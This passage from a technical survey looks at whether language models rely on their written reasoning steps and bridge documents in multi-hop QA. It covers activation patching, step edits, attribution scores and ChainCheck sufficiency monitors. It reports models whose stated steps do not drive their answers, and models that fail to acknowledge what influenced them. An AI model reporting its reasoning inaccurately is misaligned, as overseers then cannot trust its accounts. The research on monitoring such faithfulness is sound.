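| Lind, Norway | Norway | fails | may hold |
| Lind, Norway | Peru | fails | fails |

The flip-to-target rate counts both Peru answers as successes, even though one of them comes with steps that describe the old chain.

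The table has "may hold" where the steps and the answer agree, because agreement doesn't show that one caused the other. A model could work out Peru internally from documents A and C, and write the steps without using them to reach the answer. To find out whether the answer depends on the steps, the tester has to change a step while leaving the documents unchanged.

Even with unedited documents, models can write steps that the documents don't support or give answers that their steps don't establish. Chu and colleagues had people label 2,598 responses from three open-weight models to multi-hop questions whose documents contained enough information to answer them. In 539 responses (21%), at least one step lacked support from the documents and earlier steps. In 134 (5%), the steps did not establish the answer the model gave. For example, one question asked whether the director of *Please Give*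 or *Moonstruck* was born first. Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, in 1926, and the director of *Please Give* in 1960, but it answered *Please Give*.

The link from document to reasoning step failed about four times as often as the link from step to answer. However, the 5% includes only responses whose steps visibly disagree with the answer. It leaves out responses whose steps agree with the answer but did not produce it.

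### Hop-wise accuracy

The simplest check compares the stated steps with the expected ones. *PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced hop-wise accuracy for this purpose. A response counts as correct only if every intermediate answer and the final answer match the edited chain. For the Salt Road question, the model must name Reyes and then Peru.

They used it on MQuAKE questions to compare two methods that keep edited facts in a store outside the model. MeLLo has the model split the question into sub-questions, draft an answer to each and compare it with the store. PokeMQA uses a small separate classifier for the comparison. The table gives results on MQuAKE's questions about real changes over time, with only the relevant edit in the store.

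| Model and method | Final answer correct | Whole path correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MeLLo | 97.7% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, PokeMQA | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 88.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-3.5, PokeMQA | 77.0% | 68.1% |

LLaMA-2-7B with MeLLo gave the most accurate answers but almost no correct reasoning paths. Gu and colleagues found that it was mostly taking shortcuts, noting that it outscored GPT-3.5, a stronger model. Its accuracy fell to 62.6% when the store held all 96 edits, which is consistent with a shortcut that depends on having only one edit to find.

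These models are now very old, but the measure is still useful for a bridge edit because it separates a model that names Reyes from one that reaches Peru some other way. It requires the model to write its intermediate answers in a form that a program can read. A correct path may also have had no effect on the answer, since a model that would have answered Peru whatever it wrote in step 1 can still score 100%.

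### Editing the steps

A tester can check whether a reasoning step affects the answer by rewriting the step and letting the model finish. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking the Chain*, using four tasks outside multi-hop retrieval in which a fixed rule turns the steps into an answer. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking rubric items true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum of those marks. If the tester flips an item, they can calculate what the grade should become.

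They tested 12 open-weight models, with the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models switched off. They measured how often a model's answer matched its steps, and how often it matched both before and after an edit to those steps. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was roughly 20 percentage points lower on average. The largest drop was for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the biggest model in the study, on predicting the output of short programs. Its answers matched its steps 74% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit 16% of the time.

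This doesn't mean that the biggest model reasons worst. It can probably work out the output directly from the program, and it is arguably right to ignore the edited step, which contains an error. The same applies to bridge questions. If the tester changes "Mara Lind" to "Tomas Reyes" in the model's steps but leaves document A alone, the step becomes false, and a model that rereads A and answers Norway has caught the error. Editing a step can therefore show whether the answer depends on it, but a low score isn't necessarily a fault.

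Some of the misses were also calculation errors. When Somov and colleagues had the models pass their steps to an external program that computed the answer, the gap largely disappeared.

### Patching a step's activations

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (September 2026) changed the model's internal representation of a reasoning step without changing the step's text. They used their artificial knowledge base of two- to six-hop chains, in which the expected answer is known for every altered fact.

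The method, called activation patching, copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. A model computes a set of numbers, its activations, for every token at every layer. In terms of the Salt Road question, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original facts. It writes "Step 1: Mara Lind", "Step 2: Norway" and "Answer: Norway".
2. Run it on the facts with the altered author. It now writes "Step 1: Tomas Reyes". Save the activations at that name, at one chosen layer.
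3. Repeat the original run up to the end of "Mara Lind", but insert the saved activations at that name, at the same layer.
4. Let the model write the rest, and check whether it answers Peru.

In the patched run, the prompt and the text of step 1 still give Lind as the author. Only the internal state at her name is different. If the model then answers Peru, it has taken the author from its own step instead of looking the author up again.

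Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly in the required format. For comparison, they also replaced the name in the written step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable original runs | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Expected answer after patching the step | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Expected answer after editing the step's text | 88.2% | 67.6% |
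| Patching, 2-hop questions | 75–79% at every length | 68.4% |
| Patching, 6-hop questions | 75–79% at every length | 29.7% |

For Qwen3-4B, the content of most stated steps influenced the answer, and this changed little as the chains got longer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the steps had much less influence on the answer in longer chains.

Part of that decline may arise because the rate averages over different kinds of steps. Last steps, where the model only has to repeat the answer, make up half of the steps in a two-hop chain but only a sixth of those in a six-hop chain. If patching the last step always worked, the 68.4% rate at two hops would imply a success rate of about 37% for the bridge step. Those same rates would give an overall rate of about 47% at six hops. The actual figure was 29.7%, so the mix of steps can't explain the whole decline. Separate rates for bridge steps would show how much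 of the decline remains once last steps are excluded.

The study included several controls:

- **Patching the fact in the prompt.** The 83% success rate reported earlier for Qwen3-4B is a rough ceiling for what patching can achieve. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane say that patching a step reaches about 96% of it, although 76.9 divided by 83 is closer to 93%.
- **Patching a random position.** A step's saved activations, placed somewhere other than the step, produced the expected answer in 9% to 13% of cases. The position therefore matters, but the model can sometimes pick up the new entity from elsewhere.
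- **Patching after the answer.** This never changed the answer, as it shouldn't.
- **Patching in an unrelated entity.** Activations for an entity from another question, absent from the current facts, made the model answer with that entity in 1% to 15% of cases. Most successful patches therefore weren't just cases of the model repeating whatever the tester had inserted.

In Qwen3-4B, patching worked in the early and middle layers but stopped working by layer 20 of 36. Later tokens probably get the step's content from the earlier layers, so a patch after that comes too late. A patch at the very first layers is almost the same as swapping the word itself, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane use layer 8 for their main result.

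### Why text edits give higher rates

On the same Qwen3-4B steps, editing the text produced the expected answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. The gap was 20.2 points on two-hop questions and 6.6 points on six-hop questions. Patching's success rate hardly changed with the number of hops, so the gap must have narrowed mainly because text edits became less effective.

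Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its reasoning steps, and recommend treating results from such edits as upper bounds. A text edit puts the new name in the model's context, so the model may respond to the altered wording, whereas a patch leaves the wording unchanged.

The gap could also mean that patching understates reliance. A text edit changes the name at every layer, while a patch changes it at only one. If "Tomas Reyes" takes up more tokens than "Mara Lind", some of the saved activations have no matching position to be patched into. Even patching the fact in the prompt failed in 17% of cases, and those failures can't all be due to the written steps. A text edit is also a causal test, because it changes only the step. It seems safer to treat the two rates as a range, with Qwen3-4B's true reliance on its steps probably between 77% and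 88% in this setting.

Two small models from one 2025 family are too few to establish that reliance on written steps grows with model size. The result from Somov and colleagues' largest model suggests the opposite, though on a task the model could solve without the steps.

### Reasoning left over from old documents

Editing the text of a reasoning step creates a conflict between the model's reasoning and its documents. The same conflict arises in practice when a document changes after a model has reasoned from it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (October 2026) tests this case by pairing each version of the documents with reasoning that the model wrote from the other version.

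The edits in this study replace the final answer, not the bridge entity. In the Salt Road example, this would mean changing Lind's country of birth in document B from Norway to Kenya. The model reads the edited documents and writes "Lind was born in Kenya". The tester then restores document B and asks for the answer. If the model answers Kenya, it has followed its earlier reasoning instead of the restored document, which supports Norway. The study also tests the reverse, pairing reasoning from the original documents with an edited document B.

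The tester can ask for the answer in two ways. In continuation, the tester places the old reasoning in the model's thinking, after the documents, and the model continues directly to the answer. In a separate call, the tester sends a new request containing the question, the old reasoning and the documents, in that order, and asks for a short answer. The table shows how often the answer followed the current documents when there were no distractors.

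| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

When gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, continued its own reasoning on HotpotQA, it repeated the outdated answer in 69.4% of cases where the reasoning and documents conflicted. Using a separate call with the same reasoning and documents reduced this to 15.9%. When the reasoning and documents agreed, the model was right about 96% of the time with or without the separate call.

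For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, most of the difference between the separate call and continuation came from input order. Putting the documents before the reasoning in the separate call removed 60% to 91% of it. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, the same change lowered the rate by only 7.2 points, so the placement of the reasoning inside the model's thinking, or the instruction that came with it, mattered more.

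These results show that deleting the reasoning is a poor test of how much the answer depends on it. On the HotpotQA pairs where reasoning and documents agreed, deletion lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points both under continuation and in a separate call. But when the two conflicted, the model followed its reasoning far more under continuation, a difference the deletion test missed.

Memory may explain some of the behavior, but not most of it. Under continuation on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b followed old reasoning in 77.1% of conflicts when that reasoning gave the original, real-world answer, and in 61.7% when it gave the made-up substitute. The difference may come from memory or from edited documents that still imply the original answer. Neither explains why the model so often repeated a made-up answer that its documents contradicted.

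With an added instruction to verify the reasoning against the documents, Qwen3-14B followed the HotpotQA documents in 12.9% of conflicts, slightly less than without the instruction. Having it reason again, with the old reasoning presented as notes that might be wrong, raised the rate to 86.6% but took about twice as many generated tokens.

The old reasoning in these tests already contains a final answer, which the model can copy. In related tests on unedited questions, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B scored within 2 points of their usual accuracy when they kept only the last line of their reasoning. The results therefore reflect the effect of the old conclusion more than that of the bridge. A test of the bridge would keep only "The author is Tomas Reyes" from the old reasoning, restore document A, and check whether the model continues to Peru or corrects the author. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's text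 edits are close to this test, and Qwen3-4B usually continued from the altered step. In both kinds of test, small models that continue their own reasoning tend to follow it over the documents.

### Training on paired edits

Chu and colleagues used edited documents to strengthen both links through training. Their method, E-Closure, starts with the verified edits and paired solutions described earlier. Training then targets three preferences:

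- **Document to step.** With the original documents, the model should prefer "Mara Lind wrote *The Salt Road*" as the first step that differs. With the edited documents, it should prefer "Tomas Reyes wrote *The Salt Road*".
- **Question to reasoning.** When the question changes and the documents don't, the model should prefer the reasoning that fits the new question. In one example, the question changes from the country of an author's birth to the city.
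- **Reasoning to answer.** After reasoning that leads to Norway, the model should prefer the answer Norway, and after reasoning that leads to Peru, it should prefer Peru. The documents stay in their original version throughout.

To measure a preference, let *F(z | u)* be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to text *z* after input *u*. Write *u_o* and *z_o* for the original input and its matching output, and *u_c* and *z_c* for the edited ones. Each preference has two margins:

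original margin = *F(z_o | u_o) − F(z_c | u_o)*

edited margin = *F(z_c | u_c) − F(z_o | u_c)*

Both margins should be positive. A model that favors Lind from memory, whatever the documents contain, has a positive original margin and a negative edited one. Training on both margins penalizes this fixed preference.

The penalty for a margin *m* is *β* log(1 + exp((*γ* − *m*)/*β*)), with a target *γ* of 0.5 and a smoothing value *β* of 0.1. The penalty is about 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.07 at a margin of 0.5, and almost zero at a margin of 1. At the target margin, the model assigns tokens in the preferred text, on average, about 1.65 times the probability of those in the alternative. The full training loss is the usual loss for writing correct solutions plus the mean of the six penalties.

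The most informative comparison is with ordinary training on counterfactual examples. It uses the same original and edited solutions, each with its matching input, but leaves out the margins. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B with each method and tested them on 866 unedited questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses. In the table, trace reliability is the share of responses in which every step has support and the reasoning both addresses the question and establishes the answer given. ("Trace" here means the written reasoning, not a sign of editing.)

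| Average over models and datasets | Before training | Counterfactual examples | E-Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 79.8% | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Every step has support | 75.5% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| Reasoning addresses the question and establishes the answer | 86.8% | 86.1% | 91.5% |
| Trace reliability | 70.0% | 83.1% | 89.0% |

Counterfactual examples alone greatly improved the support for individual steps, but not the connection between the reasoning, the question and the answer. E-Closure did better mainly on that connection. Most of its advantage comes from MuSiQue, where trace reliability for Qwen3-32B rose from 60.0% with counterfactual examples to 79.2% with E-Closure. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, both methods were close to 100%.

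GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training data and also graded the results, so it may have favored reasoning in its own style. People therefore checked responses to 90 of the questions. They rated trace reliability at 84.4% for E-Closure and 77.8% for counterfactual examples, a gain of 6.7 points with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 12.2. The advantage seems real, though its size is uncertain. Training Qwen3-8B took about 44 hours with E-Closure, compared with 11 hours without the margins on the same type of hardware.

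Chu and colleagues also tested the three preferences directly, on 286 sets of edits held out of the training updates. A model passes a case only if both margins are positive.

| Preference | Before training | Counterfactual examples | E-Closure | Gain over counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document to step | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% | −0.03 points |
| Question to reasoning | 49.5% | 79.9% | 84.4% | +4.54 points |
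| Reasoning to answer | 74.6% | 89.9% | 100% | +10.06 points |

E-Closure made no difference to the document-to-step preference because the models nearly always preferred the step that matched the documents even before training. This result doesn't show that the document-to-step link is secure, since the test supplies correct earlier steps and two candidate sentences, one of which the documents support. A model writing its own reasoning has to find the right fact among as many as 20 passages, and a fifth of the responses that people labeled contained an unsupported step. The document-to-step margins also seem to have helped in training. Without them, Qwen3-8B's trace reliability was 83.1% instead of 87.3%.

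Chu and colleagues warn that the perfect score for the link from reasoning to answer doesn't guarantee consistent answers when a model writes freely. In Qwen3-8B's own responses, the reasoning established the answer 95.0% of the time. Some of the paper's edits change the last fact in the chain instead of a bridge, so neither link has a separate score for bridge edits.

This training is also in tension with the results on outdated reasoning. To pass the reasoning-to-answer test, a model must answer Peru after reasoning about Reyes, even though document A still names Lind. E-Closure therefore rewards following the reasoning over the documents, which gpt-oss-20b did too often under continuation. Another method in the comparison applied margins to whole responses, and so penalized the Peru response whenever the original documents were present. Models trained that way passed the reasoning-to-answer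 test in only 30.4% of cases, yet they answered 90.5% of the test questions correctly, more than models trained with counterfactual examples alone. When a model relies more on its written steps, those steps are a better guide to its answer, but the model could also be slower to drop a step when the document behind it changes. Testing E-Closure's models on conflicts between old reasoning and current documents would show whether this happens.

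## Whether attribution scores and attention find the bridge document

Attribution scores estimate how much each document contributed to an answer, without relying on the steps the model writes. If a model followed the chain in the Salt Road question, accurate scores would be high for documents A and B and close to zero for C.

### How a document gets its score

**Ablation.** The most direct method removes parts of the context and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe a common version, which they apply to sentences and single tokens but which works the same way for documents. A program removes each document with a probability of one half, records how likely the model now is to give its original answer, and repeats this with 32 to 256 random combinations. It then fits a linear formula:

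predicted effect = *w_A v_A* + *w_B v_B* + *w_C v_C* + …

Here *v_A* is 1 if document A is present and 0 if it isn't, and the fitted weight *w_A* is A's score.

**Attention.** As a model writes each token, its attention heads spread weights over the earlier tokens. Adding up the weights on a document's tokens and averaging over the heads gives the document a score from a single run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this average quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model. Their method learns how much weight to give each head, using 32 ablations on each of 2,000 training examples. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once, and the method then performed about as well as running many ablations for every new answer.

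**Circuits.** A circuit is a small set of a model's internal components that together produce a behavior. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for one by activation patching. They replaced components' activations with those from a run on an unrelated context and kept the components whose replacement most reduced the probability of the answer. Patching about ten attention heads was enough to lower that probability below 5% on average. One of these heads focused sharply on where the answer appears in the context, so the researchers use the sentences it attends to most as the attribution.

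Researchers usually check these scores by removing text. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the five highest-scoring sources and measure how far the answer's probability falls. If the score was itself computed from removals, this check mostly repeats the same operation, so an edit is a more independent test.

### Why a bridge document is hard to score

Document A identifies the author but never mentions Norway. When the model writes "Norway", a head that finds the answer's location will therefore point to document B. Basu and colleagues chose their head using single-fact questions, so their procedure did not favor heads that find bridges. The table gives their F1 scores on HotpotQA by number of hops.

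| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The scores are lower on longer questions, though not steadily, and the number of examples varies a lot between columns. HotpotQA questions normally combine two paragraphs, so the higher counts presumably refer to supporting sentences. If F1 here counts sentences, a method that found only the answer sentence would score 0.67 on a question with two supporting sentences (full precision and half recall), so scores near 0.5 are not evidence that the head finds the bridge. Basu and colleagues suggest extracting a new circuit from multi-hop questions for this purpose.

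The same head can also attribute the answer to a document the model didn't use. When Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in the context with a dash, the models answered from memory, but the head still attended to the dash.

Some methods score how well a document supports the answer, regardless of how the model used the document. In *MaxShapley* (2025), a language model splits the answer into key points and rates each source's support for each point. A set of sources is scored on each point by the highest rating in the set. The method then divides the credit by Shapley value, which is the average amount a source adds to the score over every order in which the sources could be added. If the only key point is "Norway" and the ratings are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, A gets 0.05 and B gets 0.85, although the answer can't be established without A. A longer answer that named Lind would add a key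 point that A supports.

Ablation has a different problem, because the effect of removing A or B depends on whether the other document is present. One model might need both documents, while another can answer from either, perhaps because A also calls Lind a Norwegian and B names the only country of birth in the context. The table shows the probability that each model answers Norway.

| | Needs both A and B | Either is enough |
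|---|---|---|
| A and B present | 1 | 1 |
| Only A present | 0 | 1 |
| Only B present | 0 | 1 |
| Neither present | 0 | 0 |
| **A's score from a linear fit** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Drop when only A is removed** | **1** | **0** |
| **Interaction of A and B** | **+1** | **−1** |

The linear fit gives A the same score in both columns, but a redirecting edit to A, which would also have to remove the word "Norwegian", would change only the first model's answer. Removing A alone does separate the two models, but the second model would then get a score of zero for both documents, even though it needs one of them.

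The interaction is the probability with both documents, minus the probabilities with each one alone, plus the probability with neither. It is positive when the model needs both documents and negative when they duplicate each other. Measuring interactions takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows quickly. *SPEX* (2025) reduces the computation by assuming that only a few interactions matter, and handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. The interactions it found on HotpotQA matched human annotations, which suggests it could help find bridge documents.

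### Testing a score with redirecting edits

Redirecting document A should change the answer to the expected one if A has a high score, and leave the answer unchanged if A's score is low. To make this a prediction, the tester computes the score from the original documents alone, then edits A and runs the model again.

The table shows invented results for nine questions that the model first answered correctly. The monitor predicts a flip when A's share of the total score is at least 0.30.

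| Question | A's score | Answer after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | Expected | Correct |
| 2 | 0.47 | Old | False alarm |
| 3 | 0.41 | Expected | Correct |
| 4 | 0.36 | Expected | Correct |
| 5 | 0.33 | Another | Left out |
| 6 | 0.24 | Expected | Miss |
| 7 | 0.18 | Expected | Miss |
| 8 | 0.15 | Old | Correct |
| 9 | 0.06 | Old | Correct |

Question 5 is left out because the edit changed the answer, but not to the one the edited chain leads to. On the other eight questions, the monitor's prediction matches the result of the edit five times (62.5%), the same score a monitor would get by predicting a flip every time.

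Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on flips and non-flips. The monitor correctly predicted three of the five flips (60%) and two of the three non-flips (67%), so its balanced accuracy is 63%. Always predicting a flip would score 50%.

A false alarm means that the monitor gave A a high score but the answer didn't depend on the name in it. The model may have attended to A and then answered from memory, or A and B may both have indicated Norway. A miss means that the answer depended on A despite its low score. This could happen if the monitor computes scores only when the model writes the answer, after the model has identified the author.

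Lowering the threshold to 0.16 would catch both misses and raise the agreement to seven out of eight. But a threshold tested on the same questions used to choose it will look better than it is, so the tester should choose it on separate questions.

The edits add some error. Six annotators checked 200 edited HotpotQA passages for *RAG-Stress* (2026), and only 86% of the passages passed every check. If an edited passage doesn't support the expected answer, a monitor that rightly credits A may appear to have raised a false alarm.

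The tester can also score the edited documents. If the answer changes to Peru, the weight should move from B to C while A's score stays high. Editing an unrelated distractor should leave the answer and the scores roughly unchanged.

### An early comparison on HotpotQA

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) ran a similar test on a RoBERTa model, which is now only of historical interest. They used each method's scores on an original question to predict whether the model's answer would change on altered versions.

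One set had 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether two films are both documentaries. Ye and colleagues changed the facts being compared, for example from "documentary" to "romance" for one or both films. In this example, two standard methods gave "documentary" high scores, but the model answered yes to every version, so a monitor based on either method would have raised a false alarm.

The other set had 50 bridge questions and left the bridge facts unchanged. For each question, two of the researchers each wrote a misleading sentence that answered only the main part of the question. For a question about the government position held by a woman, one added sentence said that Hillary Clinton had been secretary of state. The correct answer stayed the same, so a model that changed its answer had taken a shortcut. The predictor was the score on the main part of the question ("what government position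 is held by the woman") relative to the score on the whole question.

| Basis for the prediction | Yes-or-no questions | Bridge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52% | 56% |
| The model's confidence | 64% | 66% |
| Best method that scores single tokens | 72% | 76% |
| Ye and colleagues' method, which scores pairs of tokens | 84% | 78% |

Scoring pairs clearly helped on the yes-or-no questions, where the model has to compare two facts. On the bridge questions, the difference between 76% and 78% is one question. Ye and colleagues report each method's accuracy at the threshold that works best on these same questions, so all the attribution figures are somewhat inflated.

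These results suggest that attribution scores carry some information about shortcuts. They don't show whether the scores find a bridge document, because the researchers scored words in the question instead of documents and never changed a bridge document.

### When the model fails the first step but uses the first document

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (January 2026), Meng, Mohammed and Monz compared attribution scores with a model's ability to name the bridge. They gave Gemma-3-27B two-hop questions with both supporting documents, sometimes in different languages. They had already discarded questions that the tested models could answer with any required document missing, which removes most cases where a model could answer from memory or from a single document.

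They then asked each hop as a separate question. The model sometimes answered the full question and the second hop correctly but failed the first hop. When everything was in English, this happened for 7% of the full questions it got right. The highest rate was 33%, for Chinese questions with at least one document in another language.

Meng and colleagues tested whether the model had used the first document in these cases by removing that document's tokens and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. They did the same for the second document and calculated each one's share of the total change. On English questions, the first document's share was at least a third, and it was mostly higher when the model had failed the first hop than when it had answered everything correctly. Adding distractors on the same topic as the first document also reduced performance more than adding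 irrelevant ones.

These results suggest that the model often uses the bridge document even when its stated steps don't include the correct bridge entity. For example, it may use information from document A without being able to state that Lind is the author. A monitor that reads only the stated steps could therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignored the document. It should treat a missing or wrong step as a reason to check further, for instance by editing document A.

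The evidence has two weaknesses. Meng and colleagues asked the first-hop question in a separate prompt, so a failure there doesn't prove that the model would have written a wrong step while answering the full question. A high removal score also doesn't show that the model used the bridge fact, because removal deletes the whole document.

### Attention to the last document when the chain is broken

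In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention Qwen2.5-7B pays to each document as it writes its answer to MuSiQue questions. When the answer was correct, the last-hop document received the most attention. When they removed the first-hop document, attention to the last-hop document changed little on two-hop questions and hardly at all on longer ones.

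The table shows the model's accuracy before and after the removal, on questions whose first hop it could not answer from memory.

| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no extra training | 26.0% → 20.8% | 28.6% → 29.1% | 29.7% → 28.8% |
| Fine-tuned on MuSiQue | 63.9% → 36.2% | 57.7% → 54.4% | 56.2% → 57.2% |

Removing the first document lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on two-hop questions by 28 points, so many of its answers had depended on that document. This dependence does not show in the model's attention to the last document, which was stable. On four-hop questions, the removal made almost no difference to accuracy, so the model probably reached those answers from the later documents.

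Attention to the last document mainly shows where the model found the answer, and it can't show whether the model used the rest of the chain to get there. In the Salt Road case, a model might attend strongly to "Norway" in document B whether or not any document still links Lind to the novel.

### Heads that identify the bridge entity

The bridge may be easier to find from the question's words than from the answer. In *Read the Route* (October 2026), Liu, Tang and colleagues studied how Qwen3-4B works out whom a phrase such as "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*" refers to. The question never names him, but one of the passages identifies him as Pope John XXIII.

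For each attention head, they measured how much of its output at each word of the question comes from mentions of each entity in the passages. They then chose the eight heads, out of 1,152, that best picked out the described entity on 600 automatically generated examples, and called them addressing heads. On 400 new examples, these heads ranked the described entity first 59% of the time.

The model's accuracy also seems to depend on these heads. When Liu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with average values, accuracy on two-hop MuSiQue questions that didn't name the bridge fell from 40.1% to 19.7%. On questions that named the bridge, it fell only from 62.5% to 53.6%. Doing the same to eight random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by at most 4 points.

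Where the tester reads the scores makes a large difference. The table shows how often the bridge was among the five highest-scoring entities.

| Bridge entity | Scores from every word of the question | Scores from the last word only |
|---|---|---|
| Second bridge, three-hop questions | 85.3% | 52.3% |
| Third bridge, four-hop questions | 85.0% | 36.2% |

When the tester uses attention scores from every word, the heads find later bridges about as well as earlier ones. The sharp drop for later bridges appears only when the tester uses scores from the end of the question, just before the answer begins. This could explain some of the misses in methods that measure attention only while the model writes its answer.

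However, ranking in the top five is a fairly loose standard. In four-hop questions, the highest-scoring entity at the words describing the third bridge was correct 53.5% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance.

### Checks against changed documents

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test attribution scores against redirecting edits to a bridge document with known final answers.

The closest experiment is a smaller one by Liu and colleagues, who edited 300 passages that mentioned both the described entity and another of the same type. When they gave the described entity a made-up name, the addressing heads ranked that name first in 25% of cases. When they gave the made-up name to the other entity, it ranked first in only 3%. The heads therefore respond to what the passage states and not just to an unusual name. But 25% is low for a monitor, and Liu and colleagues didn't check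 whether the model's final answer changed.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested a different kind of detector, in which the model states what its answer relied on. They gave models a question with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. If a model gave that answer, they removed the information and sampled four more answers. They counted the information as influential if at most one of the four still matched the original answer, and as not influential if at least three did. They left out cases with two matches. A tester could use the same rule for counterfactual edits, since the answer may change by chance in a single run.

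Eleven frontier models had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.66 when reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answers. Nine of them acknowledged at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86 by training it on examples labeled by removal.

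This method needs information that points to an answer by itself, which document A doesn't do. A redirecting edit would solve this by giving A an expected answer, Peru, that a tester can look for. It's unclear whether the training would carry over to bridge documents, because training on users' suggestions alone made the models' statements about other kinds of information less accurate.

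## Whether probes and judges detect a broken chain or only the edit

Unlike attribution scores, some monitors judge whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question, so that a system can decline or search again when they don't. Testing these monitors requires insufficient contexts, which testers usually make by editing complete ones. A monitor can then score well by detecting the edit, without checking whether the facts link up. Han and colleagues designed ChainCheck (November 2026) to measure a monitor's response to the edit separately from its response to the broken chain.

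### Three versions of each context

ChainCheck compares three versions of the documents for each question. For the Salt Road question, they would be:

| Version | Document A | Document B | Chain | Edited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *The Salt Road* is a novel by Mara Lind | Mara Lind was born in Norway | intact | 0 |
| Renamed | *The Salt Road* is a novel by Karin Voss | Karin Voss was born in Norway | intact | 2 |
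| Broken | *The Salt Road* is a novel by Mara Lind | Karin Voss was born in Norway | broken | 1 |

Han and colleagues call these versions cells A, B and D, letters that have nothing to do with documents A and B.

An ordinary test compares only the original and broken versions, which differ both in whether the chain is intact and in whether the text was edited. The renamed version helps separate these differences because it is edited but its chain is intact. Document B is identical in the renamed and broken versions, so they differ only in the name in document A.

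The missing cell, C, would be a broken chain in unedited text, which nobody can make from an intact context because breaking the chain means changing the text. Deleting document B comes closest, but deletion also leaves signs of editing. ChainCheck can therefore measure the response to a broken chain only in edited text, and a monitor might respond differently to a chain that was incomplete from the start.

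### Chain effect, edit effect and selectivity

The monitor gives each version a score for how sufficient the documents are. For any two versions, the pair AUC is the share of questions on which the first version gets the higher score, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary score is AUC(original over broken), and ChainCheck adds three measures:

chain effect = AUC(renamed over broken) − 0.5

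edit effect = AUC(original over renamed) − 0.5

selectivity = chain effect − |edit effect|

Here are invented scores from one monitor on five questions:

| Question | Original | Renamed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The original beats the broken version on all five questions, so the ordinary score is 1. The renamed version beats the broken one on three of the five, which gives a chain effect of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The original beats the renamed version on four of the five, which gives an edit effect of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Selectivity is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so this monitor responds more to the edit than to the break.

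A monitor can have a selectivity of zero even if it ranks both intact versions above the broken one every time. This happens when it always ranks the original first, the renamed version second and the broken version last, because each effect can reach at most 0.5.

The broken version has one edit and the renamed version has two, which also affects the scores. A monitor that only counts edited passages ranks the original above the broken version and the broken version above the renamed one. Its ordinary score is 1, its selectivity is −1, and its chain effect is −0.5 even though it ignores the chain. For other monitors, the second edit in the renamed version may make the measured edit effect larger than a single edit would produce.

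### The systems

Han and colleagues built eight systems on Qwen3.8-27B. Two are linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, one at layer 36 and the other at the last layer. Three are larger trained readouts. One mixes sixteen layers, one pools a representation of each passage, and one uses attention over the set of passages. Two more adapt the model itself by training about 5.2 million added weights. One of these uses a separate readout, and the other outputs a one-word answer. The last is the same model used as an untrained judge. It is asked whether the passages suffice, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes". Four untrained judges from other models serve as a comparison.

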